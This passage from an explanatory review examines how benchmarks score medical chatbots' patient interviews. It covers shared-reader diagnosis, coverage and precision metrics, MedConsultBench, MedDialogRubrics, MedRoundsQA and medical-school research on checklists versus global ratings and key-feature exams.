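A shared reader removes the differences between the chatbots' own diagnoses, but its own ability also affects the scores. A very strong reader can make poor interviews look good. In the example with chatbots A and B, a reader that was right for 95% of full histories and 90% of thin ones would give A 93% and B 94%, nearly erasing the difference between them. A weak reader can also hide differences between interviews. In CLIMB, for patients with two diseases, the tree's questions led to scores 27 points higher than GPT-5.6's questions did when the classifier read the answers, but less than 10 points higher when GPT-5.6 read them.

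The reader may also diagnose more accurately when the history is in a familiar style. Rewriting an interview as a paragraph helped the older models in MediQ and CRAFT-MD, while turning it into a list lowered GPT-5.6's score by three or four points in CLIMB. A chatbot could therefore score higher because its interviews suit the reader, without learning more from the patient. It could also pass on its own reasoning. If it asks, "Does your jaw hurt when you chew? That can be a sign of arteritis", the reader sees the suggested diagnosis as well as the patient's answer.

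MedDDC-Eval warrants particular caution because DeepSeek-V3, the shared reader, also picked out the diagnoses from the text and judged which of them matched the recorded ones. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own interviews, which is surprising for a much older model. DeepSeek-V3 might have been better at this task, or it might have been more likely to accept diagnoses phrased the way it would phrase them. An independent judge, preferably a doctor, could settle this by marking both sets of diagnoses without knowing which model wrote them.

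Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 as readers of the same interviews. The trained Qwen model kept the highest total score on both sets of cases with both readers, though some lower rankings changed. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the online cases shrank from 3.6 points to 0.44 when GPT-5.4 was the reader, which the researchers accept is too small to separate the two.

That total gives a flattering picture of how stable the diagnosis results are. Half of it comes from the trajectory and efficiency scores, which stay the same whichever model reads the interviews. Subtracting them from the published totals gives approximate diagnosis scores for the online cases:

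| Chatbot asking the questions | DeepSeek-V3 as reader | Qwen3-32B as reader | GPT-5.4 as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with extra training | 41.8 | 33.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 39.5 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| Doctor-R1 | 37.4 | 26.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 | 30.5 | 30.9 |

With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the trained Qwen model no longer has the best diagnosis score. UltraMedical and Doctor-R1 score slightly higher, although the differences are too small to mean much with 70 cases. On the hospital cases, the trained model's diagnosis score was about four or more points higher than every other chatbot's with all three readers. A sensible rule would be to trust a ranking only if it stays the same with several readers, and to check the diagnosis ranking separately from the total.

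Even a perfect reader could not fully separate questioning from reasoning, because a chatbot uses its reasoning to choose each question and to decide when to stop. A strong chatbot may stop early because it has already recognised the disease. If the shared reader needs two more facts to reach the same conclusion, the chatbot loses marks even though it had asked enough to make the diagnosis itself.

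Patients will also use the whole product, so a reasonable interview by Baichuan-M2 won't help them much if its diagnosis is poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the shared reader as an addition to testing the complete system. Even the "own diagnosis" scores may not exactly reflect how the products perform, because every model had to follow the same diagnostic instructions, which may have suited some better than others.

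A test with a shared reader comes closer to real use when the chatbot only takes the history and a doctor makes the diagnosis. A clinic choosing between such chatbots would care very little about the chatbots' own diagnoses. The best reader for its test would be a group of its own doctors, although their time would limit how many histories the clinic could compare.

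## How can the information a chatbot gathers be scored directly?

To judge only the interview, a tester can ignore the diagnosis and count the facts the chatbot got from the patient. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) scored symptom collection separately from diagnosis in *AI Hospital*, and tests published in 2026 do so in much finer detail. The wording and order of the questions don't affect the basic count. But somebody has to decide which facts are worth asking for, so a chatbot can still lose marks for a sensible question.

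### From a case to a count

A language model first splits the patient's record into atomic facts. For MedConsultBench, Qiao and colleagues told the model to keep numbers and dates with the facts they belong to, so "fever for three days" is one fact. "No fever" also counts as a fact. The model must not merge facts or infer anything that the text doesn't state. A program then groups similar facts and labels them, for example as symptoms, test results or red flags, and clinicians review the result.

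Next, clinicians mark the facts that an interviewer needs, because gathering only a small share of those is a real failing. MAQuE counted every fact in a case, so its low coverage figures may partly reflect facts that nobody needed to ask about.

During the interview, the simulated patient reveals a fact only when the chatbot asks for it. Qiao and colleagues' program matches each question to the closest of their 100 question types and gives only the facts filed under that type. A question about heart trouble in the family would bring out the father's heart attack but not the antacid. A question that fits none of the types gets a stock reply with no information.

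Finally, a program checks which facts the chatbot obtained. It looks for known phrases and synonyms, and a small language model classifies the unclear cases. The program ignores any match to which this model assigns less than 75% confidence, so a chatbot may occasionally get no credit for a fact it obtained.

### Two chatbots and eight facts

Suppose a clinician marks eight facts as needed for the 61-year-old man with chest pain. Four come from the exam case: spicy food brings the pain on, an antacid relieves it, exertion doesn't make him breathless, and his father died of a heart attack at 62. The other four are invented for this example: the pain doesn't spread to his arm, he has no trouble swallowing, he hasn't lost weight, and he has never smoked. Three simple measures describe an interview with him.

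coverage = needed facts obtained ÷ needed facts in the case

precision = questions that obtained a new needed fact ÷ questions asked

efficiency = needed facts obtained ÷ questions asked

Precision and efficiency differ when one answer contains several facts. Asking "What makes the pain better or worse?" brings out both the spicy food and the antacid, so the question counts once for precision and twice for efficiency.

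One chatbot asks 16 questions, including several about the man's job, sleep and diet, and collects all eight facts. The other stops after asking what makes the pain better or worse, whether he gets breathless, whether the pain spreads, whether his family has heart trouble and how he sleeps.

| | Thorough chatbot | Brief chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 16 | 5 |
| Questions that obtained a new needed fact | 7 | 4 |
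| Needed facts obtained | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Coverage | 100% | 63% |
| Precision | 44% | 80% |
| Efficiency (facts per question) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The brief chatbot wasted only one question, but it never asked about trouble swallowing or weight loss, which can be signs of cancer of the oesophagus. The omission did no harm here because the man has neither. The thorough chatbot would have found out about either symptom, but if the man had lost patience after five questions, it might have gathered only two or three facts. A tester can show both weaknesses by reporting coverage after each question instead of only at the end.

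A single score that combines the measures depends heavily on how much it penalizes a missing fact relative to an extra question. MedConsultBench shows how extreme this weighting can be.

### Short lists from real consultations

Qiao and colleagues published MedConsultBench in January 2026. For each diagnosis, they compiled a "minimum necessary information" set of at most 12 facts that doctors typically use to confirm it or rule it out. They looked for facts that often occurred with the diagnosis in past cases, added others from guidelines and textbooks, and had clinicians prune the result. The past cases came mainly from the same 35,792 online consultations as their rules about question order. For a patient with two diagnoses, they combined the two sets.

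The main information score multiplies coverage by a bonus for speed:

score = coverage × 20 ÷ turn at which the chatbot makes its diagnosis

The chatbot asks one question per turn and has at most 20 turns. If the two chatbots above make their diagnoses at turns 16 and 5, the thorough one scores 1 × 20/16 = 1.25 and the brief one scores 0.625 × 20/5 = 2.5. A third chatbot that asked only what makes the pain better or worse, and then diagnosed reflux, would have two of the eight facts and score 0.25 × 20/1 = 5.0. Qiao and colleagues describe 1.0 as the score for obtaining all the facts at the first turn, but their published formula gives 20.

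The speed bonus also makes the published results hard to interpret, because very different interviews can get the same score. A score of 0.8 could mean 80% coverage after 20 questions or 40% after ten.

Another of their measures discourages haste. It considers only the facts that experts flagged as key:

timeliness = 1 − the average of (turn at which a key fact came out ÷ turn of the diagnosis)

A key fact that the chatbot never gets is counted as if it had been obtained at turn 20. Suppose the key facts for the man with chest pain are his answers about breathlessness and swallowing. The thorough chatbot gets them at turns 4 and 12 of 16, so its average is (4/16 + 12/16) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and its timeliness is 0.5. The brief chatbot gets the first at turn 2 of 5 and never gets the second, so its average is (2/5 + 20/5) ÷ 2 = 2.2, and its timeliness is −1.2. The thorough chatbot now scores much higher.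 But timeliness is one of the benchmark's secondary measures, which don't count towards the overall ranking, while the score with the speed bonus does.

A separate penalty applies to facts outside the set:

redundancy = weight of the other facts obtained ÷ weight of the needed facts

Red flags have a weight of 3, facts that define a condition 2 and supporting details 1. If the needed facts weigh 15 in total, and the chatbot also obtains a red flag and two supporting details that aren't on the list of needed facts, its redundancy is (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 15 = 0.33. Asking about an unlisted red flag therefore adds three times as much to the redundancy score as asking about an unlisted supporting detail, although a doctor would probably forgive the question about the red flag more readily.

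A repeated question counts as useful if it brings out a new fact. If it doesn't, an AI judge decides whether the second answer clarified anything, and the repetition counts against the chatbot only if the answer clarified nothing.

### What the 19 models scored

The table shows six of the 19 models, along with the baseline that Qiao and colleagues calculated from real consultations. The last column is an F1 score for the main diagnoses, where 1 is perfect.

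| | Information score | Redundancy | Diagnosis (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real consultations | 1.785 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning effort) | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 1.55 | 0.45 |

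Gemini 3 Pro slightly beat the real consultations on diagnosis but scored less than half as high on information. The doctors probably had an advantage because Qiao and colleagues built the lists of needed information partly from what doctors ask in such consultations. That may also be why the doctors' redundancy is almost zero. Every model gathered a large amount of unlisted information, and Llama's unlisted facts had more than one and a half times the weight of the entire needed list.

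Extended reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's information score from 0.65 to 0.75. In a check on 50 cases, a dummy chatbot that asked every patient the same questions scored 0.32, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.1, so the measure at least distinguishes a tailored interview from a standard questionnaire.

However, the information score adds little to a comparison of the models. The 19 models rank in the same order on information as on diagnosis, except for the top three.

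The extra measures are more useful for individual consultations. Qiao and colleagues looked for "hidden errors", meaning cases that a model gets right in a static test but handles badly in a full consultation, for instance by never obtaining the central evidence. Omitted questions accounted for a hidden-error rate of 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 12.8% for GPT-5.1 and 19.2% for Qwen3-32B. When the researchers also required a sound interview, Gemini's average fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and Qwen's from 0.55 to 0.39. Adding safe treatment and good answers to follow-up questions cut them to 0.52 and 0.21. (The error rates don't add up to these falls, so the breakdown is only a rough guide to the causes.)

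### More than 60,000 "must-ask" criteria

*MedDialogRubrics*, from Ant Group researchers, appeared in the same month and uses a list of criteria for each patient rather than one for each diagnosis. It has 5,200 invented patients and over 60,000 criteria, or about 12 per patient.

The researchers started each case with a disease rather than a real medical record, and compiled a profile of its main symptoms, red flags, risk factors and similar conditions from guidelines and medical encyclopedias. Language models then wrote an outline of the case, the patient's background, the detailed symptoms and finally the chief complaint. The researchers used automatic checks to find missing symptoms and contradictory timelines, and revised or discarded the cases that failed.

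Several models produced the criteria. One generated a list of questions for the case, using a database of clinical guidelines. Another scored the list for relevance, completeness, repetition, clarity and agreement with the guidelines. A verifier checked that the list met firm requirements, such as covering the red flags named in the guidelines. If a list scored too low or failed the check, another model revised it using the comments and resubmitted it.

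Three experts then voted on whether to keep each criterion, and only those with at least two votes in favor stayed. The 60,000 criteria that remained required at least 180,000 votes. The researchers merged overlapping criteria and used the experts' comments to improve the wording.

The final criteria fall into six groups. They cover the details of the main symptom, warning signs, questions that separate the possible diagnoses, medical history, lifestyle, and the effect of the illness on daily life. Each has an importance weight, and an AI judge decides whether the chatbot met it:

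score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

The experiment tested four models from 2025 in interviews of up to 12 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose quickly and peaked at about 52% around the ninth or tenth turn. GPT-5 scored less than 30% at turn 4, but overtook DeepSeek-R1 by turn 9 and was still improving in its longest interviews, so a test that stopped at turn 4 would have understated its performance. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and a large Qwen3 model never scored much above 35%.

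It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The discussion treats them as coverage and concludes that even the best model missed nearly half of the criteria, but the caption describes them as the precision with which the chatbot's questions matched the list. The distinction matters because the two can differ widely. In the worked example, the thorough chatbot had 100% coverage and 44% precision.

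In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reused 200 of these cases in October 2026 to test 20 newer models. They scored inquiry coverage and fact acquisition separately. Inquiry coverage is the share of the criteria that the conversation met, with half credit for each one partly met. Fact acquisition is the share of the recorded facts that the patient revealed, so a question that gets no answer adds nothing to it. The cases average 13 criteria and 27 facts.

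| Chatbot | Inquiry coverage | Fact acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 62% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 45% |

Fable 5.1 ranked second of the 20 on inquiry coverage but only fourteenth on fact acquisition. Both measures have limits. A chatbot can raise a subject, and so score on inquiry coverage, without learning much about it, and many of the 27 facts counted in fact acquisition may be trivial.

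These interviews were also surprisingly short. The chatbots sent four or five messages on average and met the equivalent of about seven criteria. Measuring efficiency per message would therefore reward a chatbot for packing ten questions into one message, though few patients would like that. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one question per turn.

How much information a chatbot gathers depends partly on the patient. Deng and colleagues gave the same medical facts to patients with different personalities. Fact acquisition averaged 68% with a well-informed patient who readily volunteered details and 52% with a private, hurried patient who knew little about medicine.

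### Who decides which facts matter?

If a second clinician thinks the questions about swallowing, weight loss and smoking are unnecessary for the man with chest pain, his list shrinks to five facts. The brief chatbot obtained all five, so its coverage rises from 63% to 100% even though the interview is the same. Coverage therefore depends on what someone chose to put on the list, much as per-turn similarity depended on what one doctor happened to ask.

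A list of facts that several clinicians have agreed on is much better than one doctor's reply, but clinicians don't always agree. Qiao and colleagues had annotators sort 1,847 candidate facts into essential, supporting and optional. Their agreement on which facts were essential had a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which is good for this kind of task. They often disagreed about risk factors, such as whether a doctor must ask a patient with pneumonia about smoking. The researchers treated a disputed risk factor as essential if a guideline explicitly listed it. That rule is reasonable, but a chatbot can still lose marks for skipping a question that some annotators would have skipped too.

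Medical schools have faced the same problem for decades, because examiners often mark students' interviews against a checklist. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* found a strong positive correlation between checklist marks and broader ratings of the students' skills, which suggests that a well-made checklist can reflect more than the items on it. It also notes that students adapt to the marking scheme, and that a checklist encourages thoroughness while broader ratings might encourage focus.

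### Good questions that the record can't reward

Scoring against a case record can also treat a relevant question as a mistake. *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which tests systems on artificial English dialogues about 12 diseases and 118 symptoms, describes this flaw in an earlier scoring method. That method gave a system credit for asking about a symptom only if the recorded patient had it, but few patients have every symptom of their disease. For example, many people with reflux get a sour taste in the mouth, but a system that asked about it would get no credit if the recorded patient didn't have it.

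Macherla and colleagues instead gave credit for any symptom that the data set linked to the patient's disease, whether or not this patient had it. They also lowered the score if the system's dialogue was longer or shorter than the recorded one:

score = (length of the shorter dialogue ÷ length of the longer) × (relevant symptoms asked about ÷ sentences in the system's dialogue)

A conversation counted as reliable only if this score reached a chosen threshold and the diagnosis was right. Two small models from 2019, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, made the right diagnosis in 29% and 48% of conversations, respectively. With a threshold of 0.5, fewer than 20% of either model's conversations were reliable. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but the objection applies to any test that takes its list of facts from one patient's record.

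The remedy is incomplete. Its length penalty uses the length of the recorded consultation as the correct one, so it still compares the chatbot with a single reference. The remedy also credits only symptoms of the disease the patient turned out to have. Asking the man with chest pain about breathlessness on exertion would still score nothing, because that isn't a symptom of reflux, although his "no" made heart disease less likely. A "no" can be as informative as a "yes", as in the earlier example with two diseases.

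Qiao and colleagues handle negative answers better. They store "no chest pain" as a fact in its own right, and they instructed the model that read the guidelines to include findings that must be absent. Another of their measures examines the chatbot's explanation of its diagnosis:

use of negative findings = relevant negative findings used correctly ÷ all relevant negative findings

This checks that the chatbot understood why the answer mattered, which a count of facts can't show.

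In *MedDialogRubrics*, most of the example criteria are questions to ask, so a chatbot should get credit whatever the patient answers. The criteria about possible diagnoses explicitly include the most dangerous ones. Deng and colleagues add a sensible restriction for their version of the cases. If a record doesn't mention allergies, the patient doesn't know about any, and the program must not treat the omission as "no allergies". A question about allergies can then satisfy a criterion even though it can't obtain a fact. All of these remedies still depend on the list, because a chatbot gets no credit for a useful "no" about something that isn't on it.

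### Lists written with the answer in hand

Suppose the two headache interviews in MTDiag were with different patients, one with giant cell arteritis and the other with a tension headache. A list based on the first diagnosis would include jaw pain and changes in vision, while a list based on the second might cover only topics like stress and sleep. A careful chatbot would ask both patients about their vision because it can't yet tell the two conditions apart. It would get credit for asking the first patient but might get a redundancy penalty for asking the second. A chatbot that assumed a tension headache from the start would have better precision with the second patient.

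In Ling's experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 was also better at choosing useful facts when it had already seen the whole case. Its first three choices then raised its average probability for the correct diagnosis by 0.30 and reduced its uncertainty by 0.44 bits. When it had to choose without knowing the rest of the case, the probability rose slowly over the first nine facts, and its uncertainty didn't clearly fall at any stage. A short list of the most informative facts therefore describes an interview that even the same model could plan only after seeing the answers.

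Hindsight can also enter through the patient's record, before anyone marks the needed facts. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) trained a simple text classifier to predict diagnoses from patients' written histories. It was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% from the chief complaint alone. Deleting the names of diagnoses from the histories made almost no difference (55.8%). Some of the gain is legitimate, since a patient who already has cancer would say so at the start. But 42% to 47% of the histories listed a procedure the patient had undergone, which a new patient's doctor wouldn't know at the first question. A simulated patient who answers from such a history may reveal more than a real one could.

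None of the benchmarks fully avoids this problem. Qiao and colleagues reduce it by basing each list on many consultations instead of one record, and by including facts that rule a diagnosis out, but they still choose the list according to the patient's true diagnosis. *MedDialogRubrics* started with the disease and had models write everything else to fit it. Its automatic checks also flagged cases that overlapped with similar illnesses, although such overlap often makes real patients hard to diagnose. Its criteria for separating possible diagnoses partly compensate for this, provided the experts kept the ones that turned out to be irrelevant to the patient's actual disease.

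Clinicians should ideally write the list before they learn the diagnosis, using only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint. Both headache patients would then have the same list, which would include jaw pain and vision. That list would be longer, and a chatbot would lose coverage if it sensibly dropped a line of questions after a clear answer. Clinicians could reduce that problem by making some items conditional. For example, a question about which eye is affected would count only if the patient had reported a change in vision.

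## Does gathering more information make a better interview?

An interviewer who gets a few decisive answers can do better than one who fills in most of the patient's record. Coverage scores rate a chatbot higher when it gathers more of the facts in a case, but tests of both chatbots and doctors suggest that this is the wrong way to judge an interview if every fact counts equally.

### Low coverage, high accuracy

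*MedRoundsQA*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct evidence on chatbots. It sorted patient details from 1,387 cases in medical exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine* into records with 24 fields, such as family history, tobacco use and when the symptoms began. Fifteen chatbots made a diagnosis from the full record, then made another after interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. All fifteen were less accurate after the interview than with the record, by 13 to 39 percentage points.

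The table shows seven of them. Coverage here is the share of the record's filled fields that the chatbot elicited.

| Chatbot | Coverage | Average turns | Accuracy with the full record | Accuracy after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14% | 13.7 | 72% | 42% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12% | 10.8 | 60% | 36% |
| HuatuoGPT | 37% | 10.2 | 61% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13.6 | 67% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 28% | 14.1 | 65% | 31% |
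| DeepSeek-Chat | 27% | 16.7 | 66% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 18.3 | 64% | 25% |

Kimi-K2.5 filled in less than half as much of the record as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its accuracy was 17 points higher. Across all fifteen chatbots, the correlation between coverage and accuracy after an interview was −0.14. That figure depends heavily on HuatuoGPT, without which it would be −0.45, but neither figure suggests that higher coverage helped.

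Accuracy with the full record is a much better guide (correlation 0.77). Kimi-K2.5 also had the best score on the full record, so part of its lead probably comes from its medical knowledge. But coverage had almost no correlation with accuracy on the full record (−0.02). The low-coverage chatbots didn't generally know more medicine, so differences in knowledge are unlikely to be masking a large benefit from coverage.

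Longer interviews didn't help much either. When the researchers raised the limit on turns, the chatbots asked more relevant questions, but their accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, much as AMIE's did in Tu and colleagues' study. Only HuatuoGPT gained much from a higher limit.

Three resident physicians, qualified doctors still training in a specialty, interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They were right 48% of the time and took 7.3 turns on average, while five chatbots, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were right 27% of the time and took 12.3 turns. Sixty cases is a small sample, but the worst of the three doctors got 27 cases right and the best of the five chatbots only 19. Shorter interviews weren't always more accurate, since HuatuoGPT stopped after about five turns on these cases and was right only 25% of the time.

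### Beer and cigarettes

One of the *MedRoundsQA* patients is a 55-year-old man with emphysema, a lung disease caused mainly by smoking. His record has twelve filled-in fields, including one for smoking (a pack and a half of cigarettes a day) and one for drinking (about four bottles of beer). A chatbot gets the same credit for finding out about the beer as about the cigarettes, although only the smoking points to emphysema.

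The chatbots also started each interview with the findings of the physical examination and any tests. This man's X-ray shows overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm, and he wheezes as he breathes out. A model with good medical knowledge would identify emphysema as likely before asking anything. It could reasonably ask about one or two points and stop, so its coverage would be low even though its diagnosis was correct.

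*MedRoundsQA* is therefore strong evidence against coverage scores that count every field equally. It doesn't test coverage of a shorter list that clinicians have limited to the facts that matter. In many of the failed interviews described earlier, the chatbot didn't ask the decisive questions, which gives some support to using such a list. But more facts would probably not have helped the chatbots that hedged despite having enough evidence.

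A short list of important questions doesn't guarantee a close link with diagnosis either. In MedDDC-Eval, asking more of the questions that annotators marked as important was only weakly related to whether the shared reader found a given patient's disease.

### How medical schools scored thoroughness

Medical educators had the same argument about students half a century ago. Schools taught students to take a full history, examine the whole patient and only then interpret the findings. This was mainly to stop them from jumping to conclusions or asking only questions that would confirm a favourite guess.

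*Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) described practising doctors who thought of a few possible diagnoses early on and used them to decide what to ask next. A later review, *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), concluded that thoroughness and accuracy are separate. A doctor can collect all the information and misread it, or collect too little and still interpret it correctly.

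An experiment from the same group of researchers, Gordon's *Heuristic Training for Diagnostic Problem Solving Among Advanced Medical Students* (1973), gave a series of cases to 32 students at two Michigan medical schools. Gordon added up the expense, discomfort and risk of everything each student did to reach a diagnosis, and separately counted the critical findings the student obtained. Students who obtained more critical findings were more accurate, but the combined total of expense, discomfort and risk had no significant relationship with accuracy. Gordon concluded that greater thoroughness increased this total without making the diagnosis more accurate. With so few students and cases, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from thoroughness.

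Exams of the time often rewarded thoroughness. In a written test called a patient management problem, the candidate read about a patient and chose from a list of questions, examinations and tests, seeing the result of each choice. A panel of doctors had given every option positive, negative or zero points, so a candidate could collect marks by choosing everything that seemed harmless and mildly useful. Candidates also saw questions on the list that they might never have thought to ask.

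In *Scoring and Response Style on Written Simulation Problems*, Alwood and Scheuneman (1982) observed that written simulation tests had been in use for over a decade with relatively little research on how well their scores worked.

*Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* (1988) compared nine scoring systems on 16 problems from a certifying exam taken by 4,590 first-time candidates. One system scored only data gathering, and others scored efficiency, omissions or treatment. All of them correlated highly with one another and with the candidates' multiple-choice results, so scoring data gathering separately added little information. Multiple-choice questions were also cheaper to run, and Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985) found in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem* that they gave more reliable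 scores for the same testing time.

A deeper problem was that examiners had hoped to measure a general skill at solving medical problems, which Christine McGuire, who had helped develop these tests, called a "chimera" in 1985 (quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*). Elstein and Schwarz also concluded that accuracy depends less on a doctor's strategy than on how well the doctor knows the particular area of medicine. A good interview about chest pain is therefore weak evidence that the same doctor would interview someone with a rash well. Tests of doctors need many cases for this reason, and tests of chatbots may too.

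Examiners kept the idea of an interactive case but changed what earned marks. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes a version that the National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces US licensing exams, tested in 1989 and 1990. Candidates typed their own requests without a list to prompt them, and a program matched the requests against 3,000 recognised actions. The scoring keys listed the actions that a committee considered essential to take or to avoid.

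### Experts who score below students

Medical schools also test students in person with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students move through a series of short timed tasks, called stations, many of which involve standardised patients. An examiner may score each student with a checklist of actions, an overall "global" rating, or both.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians. Each interviewed two standardised patients for 15 minutes. The family physicians got the best global ratings and the lowest checklist marks.

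In this study, the experienced doctors' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the other groups'. The study therefore shows that the two kinds of mark can give conflicting measures of expertise, but not that asking less led to better diagnoses.

In a second study with the same design, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) sorted everything the interviewers said by type. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The rest was largely sympathy, information and summaries of what the patient had said, none of which counts toward a score based on a list of questions. Most differences between the groups were subtle, and only how they used summaries differed significantly. The researchers doubted that any simple count could capture expertise, so replacing coverage with another count may not solve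 the problem.

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in a practical surgery exam. Fifty-three surgical residents performed operations on models at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating.

| | Checklist | Global rating after a checklist | Global rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
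| Consistency across stations (1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The checklist marks accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same examiner's global rating raised that to 71%. Filling in the checklist first didn't make the global rating significantly better. But sewing up a model is very different from questioning a patient, and these results depended on qualified surgeons doing the rating. A program or an untrained marker might do better with a checklist than with a global rating.

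Experts don't always score lowest on checklists. In later exams of internal medicine residents, checklist marks at most stations rose with training about as much as ratings did. The result probably depends on what is on the list. If the list contains every question a student has learned to ask, an expert who skips the unnecessary ones will lose marks.

### Why experts can ask less

*Beyond Clinical Experience* (Nendaz, Gut and colleagues, 2006) is the best direct comparison of how much doctors ask and how often they are right. Six experienced internists, six residents and six senior medical students in Geneva each saw the same seven cases, played by a standardised patient, with no time limit. After each encounter, they listened to the recording and explained why they had asked each question.

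| Average per case | Internists | Residents | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings collected | 61 | 77 | 73 |
| Relevance of the findings (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Key questions asked | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Findings collected before first considering their final diagnosis | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Length in minutes | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Correct diagnoses | 81% | 45% | 36% |

The internists collected the fewest findings and were right about twice as often. The difference in the number of findings could be due to chance. The difference in relevance is too large for that, but it is partly built into the scoring, which compared the internists with themselves. Nendaz and colleagues judged a finding's relevance by how many of the internists who got the diagnosis right had collected it, and they defined a key question as one that all of those internists had asked.

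The researchers also looked at what predicted a correct diagnosis after allowing for experience, which makes this circularity less of a concern. Each additional key question multiplied the odds of being right by 1.19, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. Considering the correct disease within the first ten questions multiplied the odds by 24, although with so few people the true figure could be from about 3 to over 200. Some of that effect must come from recognition, since a doctor who recognises a disease at once is likely to consider it early and name it at the end.

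An early hypothesis helps because it shows which answers would change the diagnosis. If a doctor suspects that the man with chest pain has either reflux or a narrowed coronary artery, it's worth asking about breathlessness on exertion, because the doctor would expect a different answer for each condition. The doctor can skip asking whether he works in an office, since the expected answer is much the same for both. A student who hasn't thought of either condition has no way to choose between the two questions and may ask both and 20 others.

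Kaufman and Patel (1991), in *Problem Solving in the Clinical Interview*, found the same pattern with a real patient. Endocrinologists, who specialise in hormone disorders, elicited significant findings from an endocrine outpatient more efficiently than residents and students did, and they made the correct diagnosis. The study used only one patient, from the experts' own specialty, so their knowledge of these diseases may explain most of the difference.

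Early guesses don't help if they are poor. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, tested 30 students on modified patient management problems and found that when they formed their first hypothesis and how many they formed made little difference. Elstein and Schwarz note that doctors who get a case wrong test hypotheses just as those who get it right do. The internists in Geneva had better hypotheses, which scored 0.69 for relevance compared with 0.49 for the other two groups.

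Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, built a chatbot that first picks a few likely diseases from the conversation so far. It looks them up in a database that links 338 diseases to their symptoms, causes and risk factors. The database also supplies competing diseases that share some of those features, so the chatbot can identify the features that distinguish them. It then asks about one of these features or, if it has enough evidence, makes a diagnosis. The system was more accurate than the chatbots they compared it with and needed fewer turns. The database also gave it medical knowledge to use in the diagnosis, so better questions may account for only part of the improvement.

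### Marking only the decisive steps

Many examiners who gave up on patient management problems moved to "key feature" cases. A key feature is a critical step in handling a particular problem, especially one that candidates tend to get wrong. It may be a question to ask, a test to order or a treatment to avoid. Candidates get marks only for these steps and can usually select only a limited number of options, so selecting everything doesn't work.

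Suppose a 70-year-old woman has had a new headache for three weeks, and her record contains 20 facts. The examiners decide that the key features of the interview are questions about jaw pain, changes in vision and a tender scalp, which are signs of giant cell arteritis. One chatbot asks at length about stress, sleep, diet and screen time. Another asks the three key questions and two others.

| | Facts obtained | Coverage | Key features |
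|---|---|---|---|
| Long interview | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| Short interview | 5 of 20 | 25% | 3 of 3 |

Coverage puts the long interview first, although it could leave the woman blind.

Counting facts can be misleading because some facts provide much more information about the diagnosis than others. In the earlier example with two equally likely diseases, asking about the strong symptom first gained 0.53 bits of information on average, and asking about the weak one first gained 0.12. Six questions about separate symptoms as weak as that one would gain a total of 0.50 bits, assuming that none of the symptoms makes another more likely within the same disease. A chatbot that asked all six would have six times as many facts as one that asked about the strong symptom, but on average it would have slightly less information about the diagnosis.

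Giving each fact a fixed weight only partly solves the problem, because how much an answer adds depends on the answers before it. Ideally, a scorer would value the answers as a set.

Key feature exams have a good record as tests of clinical decision-making. But as a model for scoring chatbots, they have the same hindsight problem as coverage lists, because examiners already know the diagnosis when they choose the decisive steps.

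### The case for thoroughness

Those who favor thorough interviews worry that the first impression of a patient may be wrong. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* names premature closure, or deciding too early, as a common cause of diagnostic error. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Clinical decision making* advises doctors that experts are less likely than novices to form a faulty hypothesis but more likely to overlook missing information. It recommends "sufficiently thorough" consultations but does not specify how thorough they should be.

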